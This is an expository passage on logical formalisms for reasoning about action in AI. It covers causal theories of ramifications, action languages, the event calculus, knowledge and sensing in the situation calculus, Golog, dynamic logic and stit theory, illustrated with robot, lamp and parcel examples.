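Thielscher's method treats the state after an action's direct effects as provisional. It then applies causal relationships, which are rules of the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", one at a time until the state satisfies every constraint. It also records which effects have occurred so far, because a relationship applies only if its cause ε is among them.

The program needs this record when a spring connects two switches so that closing either one forces the other open. If switch 1 is closed and someone closes switch 2, the provisional state has both switches closed. Closing switch 1 while switch 2 is closed gives the same provisional state, so the program can choose the right outcome only if it knows which switch has just moved.

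A program can derive the causal relationships from the constraints if an author states which fluents can directly influence which others. For the suitcase, each lock can influence the suitcase, but neither lock can influence the other. Having both locks open while the suitcase is closed violates the constraint. If the right lock has just opened, the program can repair this by opening the suitcase, but not by closing the left lock. It therefore generates the relationship "RightOpen causes SuitcaseOpen if LeftOpen". For the relay circuit, it generates nine relationships. Closing switch 3 activates the relay, which opens switch 2, although nobody has stated that switch 3 can affect switch 2. The ten circuits with a shared main switch need only 40 relationships.

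The method can also produce effects that depend on a temporary state. Thielscher modified the relay circuit so that flipping switch 1 up powers both the bulb and the relay, and added a detector that stays on once it registers light. At the start, switches 2 and 3 are closed, switch 1 is down, and the detector is off. When someone flips switch 1 up, one possible chain of effects is as follows.

| Relationship applied | Result |
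|---|---|
| Switch 1 up causes light if switch 2 is closed | The bulb lights |
| Light causes detection | The detector turns on |
| Switch 1 up causes the relay to activate if switch 3 is closed | The relay activates |
| An active relay causes switch 2 to open | Switch 2 opens |
| Switch 2 opening causes darkness | The bulb goes out |

If the relay instead opens switch 2 before the bulb lights, the detector stays off. Thielscher's method allows both outcomes, since the description doesn't specify whether the bulb has time to flash. Minimal change rules out the outcome with the flash because it includes every change in the other outcome plus one more. McCain and Turner's approach also rules it out, because the bulb is off in the final state, so no law provides a cause for the detector to be on.

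The example shows that the smallest change isn't always the only reasonable one. It is a weaker argument against causal theories in general, because with shorter time steps the moment when the bulb is lit would be a separate state, and the ordinary law that light causes detection would apply there.

McCain and Turner's earlier definition, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, requires each next state to follow from the facts that stayed the same, the direct effects and the causal laws. Thielscher also proved a partial converse, that chains of causal relationships can produce every such state if no law has a disjunction as its conclusion.

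### Action languages

Action languages let authors write such descriptions in a small, readable notation. Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced one called A in 1993. Giunchiglia and Lifschitz, in *An Action Language Based on Causal Explanation*, later based a language called C on McCain and Turner's theory. In C, the laws for the suitcase include:

- caused RightOpen if true after OpenRight
- caused SuitcaseOpen if LeftOpen ∧ RightOpen
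- caused LeftOpen if LeftOpen after LeftOpen

The "if" part refers to the new state, and the "after" part refers to the previous state and the action. The last law is an inertia law, under which an open left lock stays open unless something closes it.

Such a description defines a transition diagram, a graph with a node for each possible state and an arrow for each way an action can lead from one state to another. The suitcase has four possible states, one for each combination of lock positions. When only the left lock is open, the arrow for OpenRight leads to the state in which both locks and the suitcase are open.

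Programs can also use these theories to search for plans. Lifschitz (1997), in *On the logic of causal explanation*, showed that if the right-hand side of every law is a single fact or its negation, the theory translates into ordinary propositional formulas. Each fact must be equivalent to the disjunction of the conditions that would give it a cause. For the left lock, which this action doesn't affect, this produces two formulas:

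- LeftOpen₁ ↔ LeftOpen₀ ∧ LeftOpen₁
- ¬LeftOpen₁ ↔ ¬LeftOpen₀ ∧ ¬LeftOpen₁

Together they are equivalent to LeftOpen₁ ↔ LeftOpen₀, so the lock stays as it was. In *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, McCain (1997) used a translation of this kind in a program that answered questions and found plans by searching for truth values that satisfy the formulas.

### Working out the effects in advance

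A machine can also derive the indirect effects once, before planning starts, and build them into successor state axioms. An earlier attempt to give the parcel a letter failed because the successor state axiom implied that the letter stayed in A, while a constraint implied that it was in B. McIlraith's method avoids this by giving each constraint a direction, so that the fluent on the right of the arrow depends on those on the left. A fluent changes only through its effect axioms or the constraints that have it on the right.

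For the robot, the rule is that holding the parcel in a room causes the parcel to be in that room and not in the other one. This gives an intermediate axiom that still refers to the new situation on both sides:

ParcelAt(B, do(a, s)) ↔ (Holding(do(a, s)) ∧ RobotAt(B, do(a, s))) ∨ (ParcelAt(B, s) ∧ ¬(Holding(do(a, s)) ∧ RobotAt(A, do(a, s))))

We can now replace Holding and RobotAt on the right using their own successor state axioms, which refer only to the action and the previous situation. For possible actions in states that satisfy the constraint, the result simplifies to

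ParcelAt(B, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = Go(A, B) ∧ Holding(s)) ∨ (ParcelAt(B, s) ∧ ¬(a = Go(B, A) ∧ Holding(s)))

Previously, writing this axiom required someone to list the parcel's movement under both Go actions. If the parcel's location in turn determines the letter's, the same substitution makes the right-hand side of the axiom the condition for LetterAt(B, do(a, s)). The letter then moves with the parcel, and the theory is consistent.

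The substitution ends only if the dependencies contain no loops, so McIlraith requires that the fluents fall into layers, each depending only on the layers below. The layers rank the fluents, but a program can find this ranking from the direction of the constraints. Even Thielscher's relay circuit fits, with switches 1 and 3 at the bottom, then the relay, then switch 2, and the bulb at the top. McIlraith proved that, if the theory is consistent, the resulting axioms agree with a form of circumscription that gives some fluents priority over others. If there are no constraints of this kind, the axioms reduce to Reiter's.

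*Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) describes a working program that also produces STRIPS-style descriptions for planners, which give each action a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. In an example with three blocks, Lin lists only one effect of moving block 1 from block 2 to block 3, that block 1 is now on block 3. Rules such as "a block can be on only one other block" then imply that block 1 is no longer on block 2, that block 2 is now clear and that block 3 isn't.

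Lin's rules include some that McIlraith's layers exclude, such as the pair stating that being on another block causes a block not to be on the table, and that being on the table causes it not to be on another block. The program has to replace every variable with particular objects before it compiles the rules, so it works directly only on finite domains. Lin proved that, for certain classes of description, its output generalises to any number of objects.

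Whoever writes the constraints still has to decide which ones produce effects, and that requires knowing how the device works. In McIlraith's power plant, the pump and the manual filling system can't both be on, and this constraint is meant to prevent anyone from turning one on while the other is running. The constraint on Thielscher's spring-connected switches has the same logical form, but there, closing one switch opens the other. Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, likewise note that one can't tell from a constraint's syntax whether it produces effects or limits when an action is possible.

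### Loops and uncertain effects

Some dependencies run in both directions. If two gears mesh, for example, each turns whenever the other does. The natural causal laws are Turning(G1)₁ ⇒ Turning(G2)₁ and the reverse. If both gears are at rest and nobody touches them, they should stay at rest. But McCain and Turner's 1997 definition also counts an interpretation in which both start turning at time 1 as causally explained, because each gear's motion gives the other's a cause, and so the collected formulas imply that both are turning. Thielscher found a similar weakness in an earlier approach by Charles Elkan, in which two fluents that depend on each other could change for no reason.

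Causal relationships don't have this problem, because a chain has to start from an effect of the action, and nobody has moved either gear. McCain and Turner's earlier definition also keeps the gears still, since it derives each change from direct effects and facts that stayed the same. Within the 1997 theory, an author can replace the two laws with a single one stating that the *equivalence* of the two motions always has a cause. The equivalence doesn't determine whether the gears are turning, so they can't start by themselves, but if someone turns one, the other turns too. However, the right-hand side of the new law is not a single fact, so the simple translation into propositional formulas doesn't apply.

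Uncertain effects cause less trouble. The lamp with a loose contact, which sometimes stays off after a toggle, had no correct successor state axiom. A causal theory can replace the usual effect of toggling with

Toggle₀ ∧ ¬LampOn₀ ∧ LampOn₁ ⇒ LampOn₁

Under this law, if the lamp comes on after someone toggles it, its being on has a cause. If it stays off, the cause is inertia. Both outcomes are causally explained, so the theory allows either without predicting which will occur. Lin's *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions* extended the Caused predicate to actions of this kind.

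An action's indirect effects can be uncertain even if its direct effect isn't. In another of Thielscher's examples, a lamp is on if either of two switches is on, and the only direct effect of an action called turn-on-light is that the lamp is on. If the modeler allows the lamp to influence the switches, the method gives two outcomes, one for each switch. Physically, the switches influence the lamp, but the modeler uses the opposite direction to reason about an action that doesn't specify which switch to use.

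### Morgenstern's objections

Leora Morgenstern, who developed a rival theory with Lynn Stein, made two main criticisms of the causal approach in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argued that it didn't explain events adequately, since early causal theories had failed at reasoning back from later observations. She also argued that the situation calculus was too limited, because it didn't seem to extend to simultaneous actions and incomplete knowledge. The encyclopedia presents both criticisms as challenges for future research rather than fatal objections.

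The car example partly answers the criticism about explanation. With a causal theory, we can infer from a silent engine that the battery was dead before anyone turned the key. But if the theory also included an empty fuel tank as a possible cause, either cause could explain the silence, and the theory would provide no way to tell which was more likely.

The criticism of the situation calculus doesn't apply directly to McCain and Turner's theories, which attach facts to numbered times instead of situations. An action occurs at a time if it is true at that time, so several actions can occur at once. Facts can also change without any action. For example, a law can state that if a ball is rolling at one time, there is a cause for it to be further along at the next.

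## How do the logics treat failure, simultaneous events, time and missing knowledge?

In the basic situation calculus, an action always works if its listed preconditions hold. Actions happen one at a time with nothing in between, and the worked proofs so far start from a full description of the two rooms. Real robots drop things, share rooms with other agents and often don't know whether the lamp is on. Researchers have removed these simplifying assumptions separately, usually by adding a predicate and a rule for how its values change.

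### Actions that should work but don't

McCarthy discussed the generalisation that turning the ignition key starts a car. It has any number of exceptions, and the standard example is a potato in the tailpipe. Thielscher explains in *The Qualification Problem* why "no potato" shouldn't be an ordinary precondition. A robot would have to prove that there was no potato before expecting the car to start, and even a driver who checked the tailpipe couldn't be certain, because someone might block it while the driver walked to the front door.

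The obvious alternative is a precondition that holds by default. McCarthy (1982), in *Notes on Axiomatizing the Blocks World Relying on Circumscription*, proposed that an action has its effect if it "succeeds", and left it to nonmonotonic reasoning to determine when that is. For the robot, one could write

Poss(PickUp, s) ↔ Ready(s) ∧ ¬Ab(Parcel, s) ∧ ¬Ab(Gripper, s)

where Ready(s) abbreviates the ordinary preconditions, Ab(Parcel, s) means that something unusual stops the parcel from moving, and Ab(Gripper, s) means that the gripper has a fault. Circumscription then lets the robot expect PickUp to work until it learns of an abnormality.

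This breaks down when an action can cause an abnormality. Suppose the robot has an action called Glue, which sticks the parcel to the floor and requires a working gripper. The robot should conclude that it can pick up the parcel now, or glue it now, but not pick it up after gluing it. None of these conclusions follows. In the intended model, the only abnormality is that the parcel won't move after Glue. In another model, the only abnormality is a faulty gripper at the start, which makes Glue impossible, so the parcel never gets stuck. Both models are therefore minimal, as in the Yale shooting problem, and the robot can't conclude that it can use its gripper, even if it doesn't intend to glue anything.

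Lifschitz discovered this difficulty in 1987 and, according to Thielscher, had also found a variant of the Yale problem independently. *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (Lifschitz 1987) avoids both with explicit causal descriptions and simple forms of circumscription. Circumscription keeps the relation between actions and their preconditions as small as possible, so an action has only the preconditions that follow from the axioms. This deals with preconditions nobody has mentioned, but it helps less with the potato, because once someone lists a clear tailpipe as a precondition, the program has to show that the tailpipe is clear.

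Thielscher solves this by assuming away abnormalities that have no cause. Abnormality becomes a fluent that, by default, is false at the start and changes only if an action changes it. Gluing the parcel causes it to be immovable, so that abnormality needs no exception to the defaults. The faulty gripper does need one, which rules out the anomalous model.

The same defaults help diagnose failures. If PickUp turns out to be impossible although Ready is true, the theory implies that something is wrong with either the parcel or the gripper. A designer who knows that grippers break more often than parcels stick can rank the defaults so that the robot considers a broken gripper first.

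Some failures are one-off accidents. Thielscher wanted a robot that drops a block to assume an accident and try again, but to conclude after a second drop that the block is too slippery to carry. A slippery block is less likely than one accident but more likely than two. A fixed ranking of single defaults can't express this, so Thielscher ranked *sets* of defaults. Computation remains a problem, because an ordinary theorem prover has to rule out every listed obstacle before applying its default assumption, whereas a person starting a car doesn't even consider that there might be a potato in the tailpipe.

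Richmond Thomason, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI, complains that the standard accounts cover unsuccessful actions in too little detail. Someone in Sydney can't try to board a plane in London, while someone with an empty bank account can try to withdraw money but should expect to fail. In Lifschitz's formalisation the two cases look alike, as if anyone could perform the action of spending a million dollars at any moment, with no particular effects guaranteed if they don't have the money.

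Thielscher distinguishes an action that is impossible from one that is possible but has the wrong result, such as a block slipping out of the gripper on the way. But moving a block counts as impossible both when the robot tries and the block is stuck, and when the robot is in the wrong room. The difference matters for planning because a robot that tries uses battery power and may damage the object, for example by tearing a parcel. Someone writing the axioms can add a separate action, TryPickUp, with its own effects. That works for one action, but Thomason asked for a systematic theory of how actions and plans go wrong.

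### Putting events on a timeline

McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, objected that the situation calculus describes the world before and after a move but none of the infinitely many states during it. Some events hardly change any facts. Someone who runs three laps of a track ends up where they started and somewhat tired, much as they would after four, so a list of effects doesn't identify what they did. McDermott gave each state a date on a continuous scale, let possible histories branch towards the future, and defined an event as the set of time intervals over which it happens exactly once.

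The event calculus uses a single timeline instead. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986 as a form of logic programming, especially for databases. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* presents a version in first-order logic with circumscription, built on five main predicates.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Happens(a, t) | Event a occurs at time t |
| Initiates(a, f, t) | Fluent f starts to hold after a occurs at t |
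| Terminates(a, f, t) | Fluent f stops holding after a occurs at t |
| HoldsAt(f, t) | Fluent f is true at t |
| Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) | Some event between t₁ and t₂ terminates f |

The central axiom is

Happens(a, t₁) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → HoldsAt(f, t₂)

A fluent is true at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and nothing has terminated it since. A similar axiom covers fluents that were true at time 0.

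Suppose the robot picks up the parcel at time 2, goes from A to B at time 5 and drops the parcel at time 9. The effects that matter are:

- Initiates(PickUp, Holding, t)
- Terminates(Drop, Holding, t)
- HoldsAt(Holding, t) → Initiates(Go(A, B), ParcelAt(B), t)
- HoldsAt(Holding, t) → Terminates(Go(B, A), ParcelAt(B), t)

We can show that the parcel is in B at time 12 without deriving its location at each moment before then. PickUp initiates Holding at time 2, and no event occurs between 2 and 5, so the robot is holding the parcel when it sets off. Going to B therefore initiates ParcelAt(B) at time 5. The only event between 5 and 12 is Drop, which terminates Holding but not ParcelAt(B), so the parcel is still in B at time 12.

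The central axiom only gives conditions for a fluent to be true, so it can't show that the robot's gripper is empty at time 10. Shanahan's fuller version adds corresponding axioms for when fluents are false.

The argument also assumed that nothing else happened. Shanahan formalizes this by circumscribing Happens, which rules out unlisted events, and separately circumscribing Initiates and Terminates, which rules out unlisted effects. The separation prevents the Yale shooting anomaly because the effect descriptions alone determine what waiting can do, so the program can't conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived. In most cases, the result is equivalent to replacing each list with an "if and only if" formula, much as Reiter did. But if someone later reports that the robot went back to A at time 7, the program can add that event and withdraw its conclusion, because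 the return trip clips ParcelAt(B).

Planning here is abduction, because a planner has to find Happens formulas that would make the goal true rather than prove that a suitable situation exists. A 1997 contribution to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* defended the situation calculus on this point. Since a situation is a history of actions, a plan is an object in the language that other formulas can refer to and describe.

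### Soup bowls and filling tanks

A logic with explicit times can represent simultaneous events by giving them the same time, but their joint effect may not be the sum of their separate effects. In a standard example, lifting only the left side of a full soup bowl spills the soup, as does lifting only the right side, but lifting both sides together raises the bowl without spilling any.

Shanahan handles this with another predicate. The formula Cancels(LiftLeft, LiftRight, Spilled) means that lifting the left side cancels the effect that a simultaneous lift of the right side would have on Spilled. A second formula covers the reverse. The central axiom now also requires that no simultaneous event cancels the effect. If both lifts happen at time 10, each cancels the other's spill, and the soup stays in the bowl. Under a separate effect formula, the combined action, LiftLeft & LiftRight, terminates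 OnTable. Someone has to supply these formulas, but only for the pairs of actions that interfere.

Continuous change needs a different addition. Suppose a tank is empty, someone turns on the tap at time 5, and the water rises by one unit per unit of time until it reaches the rim at level 10. Turning on the tap initiates Filling. A Trajectory formula then gives the level as a function of how long the tank has been filling, so at time 12 the level is 7.

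Inertia would keep the level at 0, so Shanahan uses a predicate called Releases, which exempts a fluent from inertia after an event. Turning on the tap releases the water level, and the Trajectory formula then determines it. Under another rule, an Overflow event happens whenever the tank is filling and the level is 10. The program can infer that this happens at time 15, although nobody listed it among the events. Overflow ends the filling, starts the spilling and makes the level subject to inertia again, so the level stays at 10.

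### What the robot knows

None of this lets a robot represent its own ignorance. In *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) imagine an agent facing two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a monster. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2" provably reaches the treasure, but the agent can't carry it out because it doesn't know which door the treasure is behind.

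A logic can represent this by keeping track of the situations that the agent considers possible. The formula K(s′, s) means that in situation s, as far as the robot knows, it could be in s′. The robot knows something if it is true in all of these situations:

Know(φ, s) means ∀s′ (K(s′, s) → φ(s′))

Moore first adapted this idea from the logic of knowledge to the situation calculus. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque then treated K as another fluent, with its own successor state axiom. If the robot has an action Look, which tells it whether the lamp is on, the axiom for possible actions is

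K(s₂, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃s₁ [Poss(a, s₁) ∧ K(s₁, s) ∧ s₂ = do(a, s₁) ∧ (a = Look → (LampOn(s₁) ↔ LampOn(s)))]

After an ordinary action, the robot considers possible every situation that would result from doing that action in a situation it previously considered possible. Look also rules out the situations in which the lamp's state differs from its actual state.

Suppose the lamp is off, but the robot doesn't know this. At the start it considers two situations possible, S0 and another that is just like it except that the lamp is on. It then picks up the parcel, looks at the lamp and toggles it.

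| Last action | Situations the robot considers possible | What it knows about the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two, one with the lamp off and one with it on | Nothing |
| PickUp | Two, one with the lamp off and one with it on | Nothing |
| Look | One, with the lamp off | It is off |
| Toggle | One, with the lamp on | It is on |

The robot doesn't need to look again after toggling the lamp. The ordinary successor state axiom for LampOn applies in every situation the robot considers possible, so what it has learned carries forward without extra frame axioms. Son and Baral (2001) summarise Scherl and Levesque's proofs that sensing changes no fluent except K, that other actions affect K only as appropriate, and that regression still works when a plan includes sensing.

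Now suppose the goal is to have the lamp on. No fixed sequence of actions guarantees this. A sequence with an odd number of toggles works only if the lamp was off, and one with an even number works only if it was on. Adding a look to the sequence doesn't help, since looking doesn't change the lamp. The plan has to branch, with the robot toggling the lamp only if it is off. The robot must look first so that it knows which branch to take.

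Defining exactly when an agent is able to achieve a goal is surprisingly hard. Lespérance and colleagues use the example of an agent felling a tree without knowing how many chops it will take. If the agent can sense whether the tree is down, it can alternate between sensing and chopping until it succeeds. One step-by-step definition of ability wrongly implies that the agent can't fell the tree. Under this definition, an agent is able to reach a goal if it knows that the goal already holds, or if it knows of an action after which it will be able to reach the goal, and it counts as able only when these two rules require it. They don't require it here, because the agent knows of no number of chops that is sure to be enough.

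Lespérance and colleagues instead require a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The agent must know that by following the rule it will reach a situation where it knows the goal holds, and that it will know at every step which action comes next. This definition gives the right result for the tree example, and also for the version in which the agent cannot sense whether the tree is down and so cannot achieve the goal.

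An agent has more trouble keeping its knowledge up to date when other agents can also act. In their paper on programming agents, Lespérance and colleagues consider two simple policies. The first assumes that every agent notices every action, which is often false. The second allows for any number of unseen actions at every step, so an agent quickly loses most of what it knew. For example, if other people can use the lamp, the robot can know that the lamp is off only until the next step. The second policy was workable in their application, a meeting scheduler, because only a user's own software agent could change that user's schedule.

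### Programs with gaps in them

Searching for a plan from scratch is often infeasible, particularly if the agent doesn't know everything and other agents can interfere. Golog, a programming language based on the situation calculus, lets a person write down the parts of a plan they already know and leave the rest to search. Its basic steps are the actions of a theory like the robot's, and it combines them with these constructs, many of which also appear in dynamic logic:

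- δ₁; δ₂ means do δ₁ and then δ₂.
- φ? means continue only if φ is true at this point.
- (δ₁ | δ₂) means do either one.
- πx. δ(x) means choose some object x and do δ for it.
- δ* means repeat δ any number of times, including none.
- "If", "while" and procedures work as in other programming languages.

For example, this program gets the parcel into B with the lamp on:

while ¬ParcelAt(B) do (PickUp | Go(A, B)); if ¬LampOn then Toggle

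The "while" loop covers only the choice in brackets. If the interpreter first tries Go(A, B), it gets stuck, because the robot is then in B and can't pick up the parcel or go from A to B. The interpreter backtracks and tries PickUp. The robot can't pick up the parcel twice, so the next action must be Go(A, B), which ends the loop. The lamp is off, so the last action is Toggle. From the usual starting position, the robot can perform 22 sequences of three actions, and the program allows only PickUp, Go(A, B), Toggle.

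A Golog program δ abbreviates a logical formula, Do(δ, s, s′), which means that running δ in situation s can end in situation s′. For a single action a, the formula is Poss(a, s) ∧ s′ = do(a, s). For a test φ?, it is φ(s) ∧ s′ = s. For a sequence, it requires an intermediate situation in which the first part ends and the second begins. Loops need second-order logic, because a first-order formula can't express "after some finite number of repetitions". Running a program means proving that a final situation exists and reading off the actions, as in Green's planner, but the prover only has to consider histories that fit the program. The preconditions and effects still come from the action theory, so the programmer doesn't have to write code to track where the parcel is.

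More searching remains when the programmer leaves more choices open. At one extreme, a program without any choices only needs checking. At the other, "choose any action, repeat as often as you like, then test whether the goal holds" is just planning. The final test also matters in programs between these extremes. An example by Lespérance and colleagues repeatedly picks a block on the table and puts it away, then tests that no block is left. Without the test, stopping before putting any blocks away would be a correct execution.

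When an agent can sense its surroundings, whether a program is adequate also depends on who executes it. Suppose the agent at the two doors can look through a window first. The program "look, choose a door, go through it, and test that you are at the treasure" then works only if the agent reasons ahead to the final test before choosing. An executor that doesn't reason ahead might walk through the wrong door, so its program must tell it to take door 1 if the treasure is there and door 2 otherwise.

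Some of these formalisms have been used to control robots. Shanahan built a planner that uses abduction in the event calculus, and it became the basis of a robot control system that also uses abduction to interpret sensor data. FLUX, a programming language based on Thielscher's fluent calculus, has controlled which actions robots take. When planning, it assumes that actions will succeed as they normally do, and when one fails, it reasons about which assumption was wrong. Both systems date from around 2000. In a 2024 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia still counted robot planning and execution among the successes of logical formalisation, though on a smaller scale than the human-level AI McCarthy had in mind.

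## How do modal logics describe action and agency?

A Golog program abbreviates a formula about situations, so statements about it contain many terms like do(Toggle, S0). Modal logics avoid these terms by adding operators to ordinary logic, the best known of which are "necessarily" and "possibly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* divides modern theories of this kind into two groups. In dynamic logic, the operator names an action, as in "after toggling, the lamp is on". In stit theory, short for "seeing to it that", the operator names an agent but not an action, as in "the robot sees to it that the lamp is on".

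### Programs inside formulas

Vaughan Pratt introduced dynamic logic in 1976 for reasoning about computer programs, after students on a course suggested the connection with modal logic. According to Friedrichsdorf's *Dynamic logics* (1998), Krister Segerberg had the idea in 1980 of treating the programs more generally as an agent's actions. The formula [α]φ means φ is true after every way of carrying out the action α, and ⟨α⟩φ means φ is true after at least one.

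The models are labelled transition systems, which are graphs with a node for each state and labelled arrows for the actions. The robot's graph has 12 states and 32 arrows. The formula [α]φ is true in a state if every α-arrow from that state leads to a state where φ is true. A robot that toggles the lamp twice returns to the state it started in, because a state, unlike a situation, is not a history.

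Herzig and Varzinczak compare the laws of the two formalisms in *Metatheory of actions*. Here are some of the laws for the robot, where ⊤ is always true and ⊥ is always false.

| Kind of law | Dynamic logic | Situation calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | ¬LampOn → [Toggle]LampOn | ¬LampOn(s) → LampOn(do(Toggle, s)) |
| When an action is impossible | ¬Holding → [Drop]⊥ | ¬Holding(s) → ¬Poss(Drop, s) |
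| When an action is possible | Holding → ⟨Drop⟩⊤ | Holding(s) → Poss(Drop, s) |

[Drop]⊥ works because no state makes ⊥ true, so a state can satisfy the formula only if it has no Drop-arrows.

Unlike the term do(Toggle, s), the modal version allows an action to have more than one possible outcome. For example, ⟨Toggle⟩LampOn ∧ ⟨Toggle⟩¬LampOn means that toggling might or might not turn the lamp on, as when the lamp has a loose contact.

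Propositional dynamic logic, the version without quantifiers, builds complex programs with four constructs that Golog also has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* gives an axiom for each construct.

| Program | Meaning | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| α; β | Do α, then β | [α; β]φ ↔ [α][β]φ |
| α ∪ β | Do either one | [α ∪ β]φ ↔ [α]φ ∧ [β]φ |
| ψ? | Continue only if ψ is true | [ψ?]φ ↔ (ψ → φ) |
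| α∗ | Repeat α any finite number of times, or not at all | [α∗]φ ↔ φ ∧ [α][α∗]φ |

"If the lamp is off, toggle it" becomes (¬LampOn?; Toggle) ∪ LampOn?. To prove that the lamp is on afterwards, we use the first three axioms to reduce the claim to ¬LampOn → [Toggle]LampOn and LampOn → LampOn. The first is an effect law and the second is trivial.

The robot's plan for getting the parcel into B with the lamp on is also a single formula:

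RobotAt(A) ∧ ParcelAt(A) ∧ ¬Holding ∧ ¬LampOn → ⟨PickUp; Go(A, B); Toggle⟩ (ParcelAt(B) ∧ LampOn)

Square brackets would be too weak here. From the same start, [Go(A, B); PickUp]φ is true for any φ, because the robot can't pick up a parcel it has left in the other room, so the program can't be carried out. Angle brackets guarantee that the plan can run to the end, but only because each of this robot's actions has just one outcome. If PickUp sometimes missed, ⟨PickUp; Drop⟩⊤ would only mean that the robot might get as far as dropping the parcel. To guarantee that it could, we would need ⟨PickUp⟩⊤ ∧ [PickUp]⟨Drop⟩⊤.

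### Proving that a program works

Before Pratt, Tony Hoare devised a calculus for statements of the form {A}α{B}, meaning that if A is true when program α starts, B is true when it finishes. In dynamic logic this is A → [α]B, and Hoare's rules for sequences and loops follow from the axioms. A proof of this kind covers every possible input, not just those that were tested.

The formula A → [α]B doesn't show that the program α finishes. A robot that toggles the lamp forever satisfies it for every A and B, since the robot never reaches a final state. For a program with only one possible run, A → ⟨α⟩B rules this out. For other programs, propositional dynamic logic needs an extra operator to state that a loop can go on forever.

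Loops also need a principle of induction:

φ ∧ [α∗] (φ → [α]φ) → [α∗]φ

If φ is true now, and each further round of α would keep it true, then φ is true after any number of rounds. Segerberg proposed a set of axioms including this one in 1977. The proof that they were complete had a flaw, and Rohit Parikh published the first correct proof in 1978.

Golog needed second-order logic to define loops, but propositional dynamic logic has them built in. An algorithm can determine whether any formula of propositional dynamic logic is satisfiable, which is impossible for first-order logic in general, though it takes exponential time in the worst case. However, propositional dynamic logic has no quantifiers over objects, so a hundred lamps need a hundred separate fluents.

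### The frame problem again

Suppose the lamp is on and the robot keeps carrying the parcel back and forth. By induction, the lamp stays on if each trip leaves it on. But the effect laws don't entail that going from A to B leaves the lamp on, LampOn → [Go(A, B)]LampOn, so dynamic logic has the frame problem too.

One solution adds a dependence relation to the logic. An entry a ⇝ l means that action a may make l true, where l is a fluent or its negation. The robot needs 12 entries:

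- Toggle ⇝ LampOn and ¬LampOn
- PickUp ⇝ Holding
- Drop ⇝ ¬Holding
- Go(A, B) ⇝ RobotAt(B), ¬RobotAt(A), ParcelAt(B) and ¬ParcelAt(A)
- Go(B, A) ⇝ the same four with A and B exchanged

The relation then restricts which arrows a model may contain. A fluent that is true before an action must stay true unless the relation has an entry for that action making it false, and likewise for fluents that are false. Since Go(A, B) ⇝ ¬LampOn is not in the list, every Go(A, B)-arrow from a state with the lamp on leads to a state where it is still on. Of the 60 possible pairs of an action with a fluent or its negation, 48 are not in the list, and each of these replaces a frame axiom that would otherwise have to be written.

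This is explanation closure in another form, and Herzig and Varzinczak report that it covers Reiter's solution. But an entry in the relation means only that an action may have an effect, with no conditions attached. Go(A, B) may move the parcel, so the relation alone doesn't guarantee that the parcel stays behind when the robot isn't holding it. Whoever writes the domain description has to add ¬Holding ∧ ParcelAt(A) → [Go(A, B)]ParcelAt(A), and a similar law for the return trip.

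The list must also include indirect effects. Suppose the parcel contains a letter, and a constraint requires the two to be in the same room, but the list lacks Go(A, B) ⇝ LetterAt(B). If the robot carries the parcel from A to B, the constraint requires the letter to be in B, but the relation requires it not to be. No state meets both requirements, so the theory implies that a robot holding the parcel can't leave A.

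A theory can be consistent and still have absurd consequences of this sort. In one of Herzig and Varzinczak's examples, it is always possible to tease a turkey, teasing makes it walk, and anything that walks is alive. The theory therefore implies that the turkey is immortal, because teasing a dead one would bring it to life, and teasing isn't listed as having that effect. Herzig and Varzinczak give an algorithm that finds every such unintended constraint, although the computation required can grow exponentially. A person still has to choose the repair, such as allowing only live turkeys to be teased.

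### From Anselm to "seeing to it that"

The other tradition is much older. Segerberg's *Getting Started* (1992) begins its history with St Anselm, who studied the Latin verb *facere*, "to do", in the eleventh century. Anselm distinguished making someone not be dead from merely not making them be dead.

The position of "not" matters in law. In 1957 Stig Kanger began to analyse rights by combining "ought" with "causes that", which by 1968 had become "it shall be that" and "sees to it that". The owner of a parcel has a claim if the courier shall see to it that the parcel arrives, but only an immunity if the courier shall not see to it that the parcel doesn't arrive. A courier who does nothing violates only the claim.

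Georg Henrik von Wright described acting as interfering with the course of nature. An agent produces a state only if the state is absent and would remain absent if nobody acted. Segerberg tried to turn this into a formal truth condition and found it incomplete, because someone else's action might bring about the state while the agent does something irrelevant.

Brian Chellas gave the first full semantics for "sees to it that" in 1969, and Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed stit theory from 1988. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, survey the versions that followed. All of them use a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choices partition the histories passing through that moment, so each of these histories belongs to exactly one choice. The agent's choice limits the future to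 one set of histories, and other agents or chance determine which of them comes about.

In the version named after Chellas, agent i sees to it that φ at moment m on history h if and only if φ is true at m on every history in the same choice of i as h. Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* adds the condition that φ is false on some other history through m.

### A lamp that would have gone out anyway

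Suppose a lamp is on shortly before midnight. The robot and a person each have a button that turns it off, and each either presses it or waits. In a second version, a timer also cuts the power at midnight.

| History | Robot | Person | Lamp at midnight, no timer | Lamp at midnight, with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Presses | Presses | Off | Off |
| h₂ | Presses | Waits | Off | Off |
| h₃ | Waits | Presses | Off | Off |
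| h₄ | Waits | Waits | On | Off |

The robot's two choices are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. Let φ be "the lamp is off at midnight".

With the timer, φ is true on every history, so under Chellas's operator the robot sees to it that φ even when it waits. The deliberative operator's second condition gives the natural answer here, that the robot never sees to it that φ, because none of its choices would have left the lamp on.

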